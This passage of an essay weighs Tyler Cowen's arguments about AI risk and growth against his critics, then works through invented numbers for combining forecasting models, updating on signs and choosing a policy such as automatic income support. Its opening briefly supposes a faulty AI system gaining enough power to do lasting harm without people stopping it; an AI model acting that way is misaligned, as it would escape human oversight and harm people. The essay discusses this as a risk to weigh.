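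Cowen could reply that a faulty system would cause human extinction only if it also gained enough power to do lasting harm and people failed to stop it. Those steps depend on how institutions react, which is harder to test in a laboratory. But Cowen's doubts are mainly about longer-term forecasts, so they would be no reason to dismiss the danger if a faulty system could do great harm within months.

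### Cowen's answer to his critics

In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation" that ignored his point that AI was "happening anyway." This is partly fair, because Alexander quotes Cowen on uncertainty and then on taking the plunge, but leaves out the passage in between about stability ending regardless. With that passage restored, Cowen is comparing the available options, so he does not need to claim that everything will be fine. If nobody can stop AI, even a high chance of disaster may not justify trying to stop it.

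Cowen also said that Alexander had neglected Knightian uncertainty. The term, named after the economist Frank Knight, refers to situations in which nobody has a sound basis for stating the odds. Cowen suggested that people cannot make AI much safer until they have seen more progress.

This version of the argument avoids the fallacy but depends on a forecast that AI is unstoppable, which Cowen has kept defending. In March 2026, he argued in The Free Press that America's enemies would not slow down even if its government did. Later that year, also in The Free Press, he answered "Not much" when asked what could stop AI or significantly slow it. He again predicted from precedent, pointing out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

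The forecast has held up so far, but it does not show that every way of going ahead is equally dangerous. A government that cannot stop AI might still be able to require tests, delay a release or pay for safety research.

Cowen has also argued that people who worry about AI have not met the burden of proof. On his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2025), he said they had refused to develop a peer-reviewed literature, market prices did not support their view, and superforecasters mostly disagreed with it. He thinks peer review helped climate science separate strong claims, such as warming itself, from weaker ones about its rising costs.

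Richard Ngo, who then worked on OpenAI's governance team, had partly answered the demand for papers in a comment published by Marginal Revolution (2023). He agreed that researchers should have written more formal papers, and knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. But he meant his own paper only to establish the danger as a credible hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority.

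Market prices are hard to interpret as evidence. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Someone who expects AI to become powerful and then dangerous may want the same shares, for now, as someone who expects it to become powerful and stay safe. The superforecasters' record on AI is mixed too, since they badly underestimated its progress in mathematics. And if nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, neither can traders or superforecasters.

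Cowen has since become less agnostic. Fortune (2026) reports his prediction that AI will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. He told Sana that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual American growth, raising it from perhaps 2 percent to 2.5 percent. After 30 years, that would make the economy only about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. Even so, he expects people to marvel then at how different the world has become. He explains that growth figures poorly measure things that used to be impossible, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer.

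He had said that nobody was good at making medium- and long-term predictions like these. He supports them partly with precedents. Better software raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point in the late 1990s, and he thinks electricity may be the best analogy for AI. He also has a causal explanation, that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. When the interviewer, Joel Hellermark, asked whether he was assuming that people would always be the bottleneck, he said yes. His forecast is more useful than radical agnosticism because others can watch whether that assumption continues to hold.

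### Combining models that disagree

Someone who finds neither Cowen nor his critics convincing can give some weight to several models of the future. One is the continuity model that Narayanan and Kapoor set out for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and another is a break model like the one in *AI 2027*. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim in such a break model combines a direction with a speed and scale. Someone could therefore form a third model by accepting the direction but expecting the change to take decades.

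An example with two models shows how to combine them. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a "drastic change" means that within ten years AI does most of the office work that people now do for pay. A forecaster gives the continuity model a weight of 70 percent and the break model 30 percent. The chance of a drastic change is 2 percent under the continuity model and 50 percent under the break model. The combined forecast is

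(0.7 × 2%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 1.4% + 15% = 16.4%

More than 90 percent of this figure comes from the model the forecaster thinks is less likely. If the forecaster had used only the more likely model, the figure would have been 2 percent.

Now suppose the forecaster names a sign to watch for over the next year. It has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the break model is right and a 20 percent chance if the continuity model is right, so it is three times as likely under the break model. In 100 imagined cases, 30 would follow the break model and 18 of those would show the sign. The other 70 would follow the continuity model and 14 of those would show it. If the sign appears, the break model's weight therefore rises to 18 out of 32, or about 56 percent, and the combined forecast becomes

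(0.44 × 2%) + (0.56 × 50%) ≈ 29%

If the sign does not appear, the break model's weight falls to 12 out of 68, or about 18 percent, and the forecast falls to about 10 percent. A rarer sign, with chances of 6 and 2 percent, would raise the forecast just as much if it appeared, but its absence would leave the forecast at about 16 percent.

The forecaster should count each piece of evidence only once. If a company announces a result and a newspaper reports it, treating these as two independent signs would raise the forecast from 29 to 40 percent without any new information.

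Both models might also be wrong. Suppose the forecaster, before seeing any sign, sets aside 10 percent for possibilities that nobody has thought of and reduces the other weights in proportion. The two models then contribute about 15 percentage points, and the unknown possibilities could add from zero to 10 more. The forecast becomes a range from about 15 to 25 percent, which reflects some of Cowen's agnosticism.

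### Choosing what to do and what to watch for

The forecaster might be advising a government that has to choose a policy now. The costs below are also invented and are in arbitrary units. They include the cost of the policy and of any harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Cost without a drastic change | Cost with a drastic change | Average cost at 16.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no preparations | 0 | 100 | 16.4 |
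| Set up income support that starts automatically if employment falls sharply | 3 | 40 | 9.1 |
| Rebuild the whole tax and benefit system now | 30 | 20 | 28.4 |

Automatic support is never the cheapest policy in hindsight, but its cost is tolerable in both cases. It has the lowest average cost if the chance of a drastic change is between about 5 and 57 percent, so the government doesn't need a precise forecast to choose it. If a mistake would be permanent, the government might reasonably accept a higher average cost to avoid the worst outcome.

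Naming signs in advance makes it harder for supporters of either model to explain away an unwelcome result. A useful description of a sign states what someone will measure, by what date, and how likely each result is under each model. Estimating those probabilities beforehand may also help people respond more to strong evidence than to weak evidence.

Cowen told Sana that he would immediately raise his growth estimate if he saw highly inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to integrate AI. He meant government, much of higher education and the worst parts of health care. To make this a test, he would need to choose a date and a measure, such as the share of hospitals that have reorganized their work around AI.

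Waiting for signs of abrupt change works only if they appear early enough to act on. If Yudkowsky is right that the years before such a change could look ordinary, a government would have to set up income support before it saw any sign.

### Whether the starting weights are arbitrary

Nobody can calculate from history that the continuity model deserves a weight of 70 percent. Other starting weights give quite different forecasts:

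| Starting weight on the break model | Chance of a drastic change before the sign | Chance after the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 14% |
| 30% | 16.4% | 29% |
| 50% | 26% | 38% |

The forecast therefore depends heavily on a judgment that people can dispute, and the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts grows after one sign appears.

The choice of policy depends much less on the starting weights. Anyone who starts between 10 and 50 percent would choose automatic support, both before and after the sign. Someone who starts at 1 percent would make no preparations, but a second, independent sign of the same strength would raise their forecast to 6 percent and change the decision. Real governments know the costs only roughly, so they would also need to check whether different costs would change their choice.

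Someone who takes Knightian uncertainty seriously might refuse to assign any probabilities. That person could instead work out how much more each policy could cost than whichever one turned out to be best, and choose the policy with the smallest maximum difference. The maximum is 80 for making no preparations, 30 for rebuilding the system, and 20 for automatic support, so this rule also favors automatic support. Minimizing the largest possible cost would favor rebuilding, which never costs more than 30. Because the two rules favor different policies, people who refuse to state probabilities still have to decide which rule to use.
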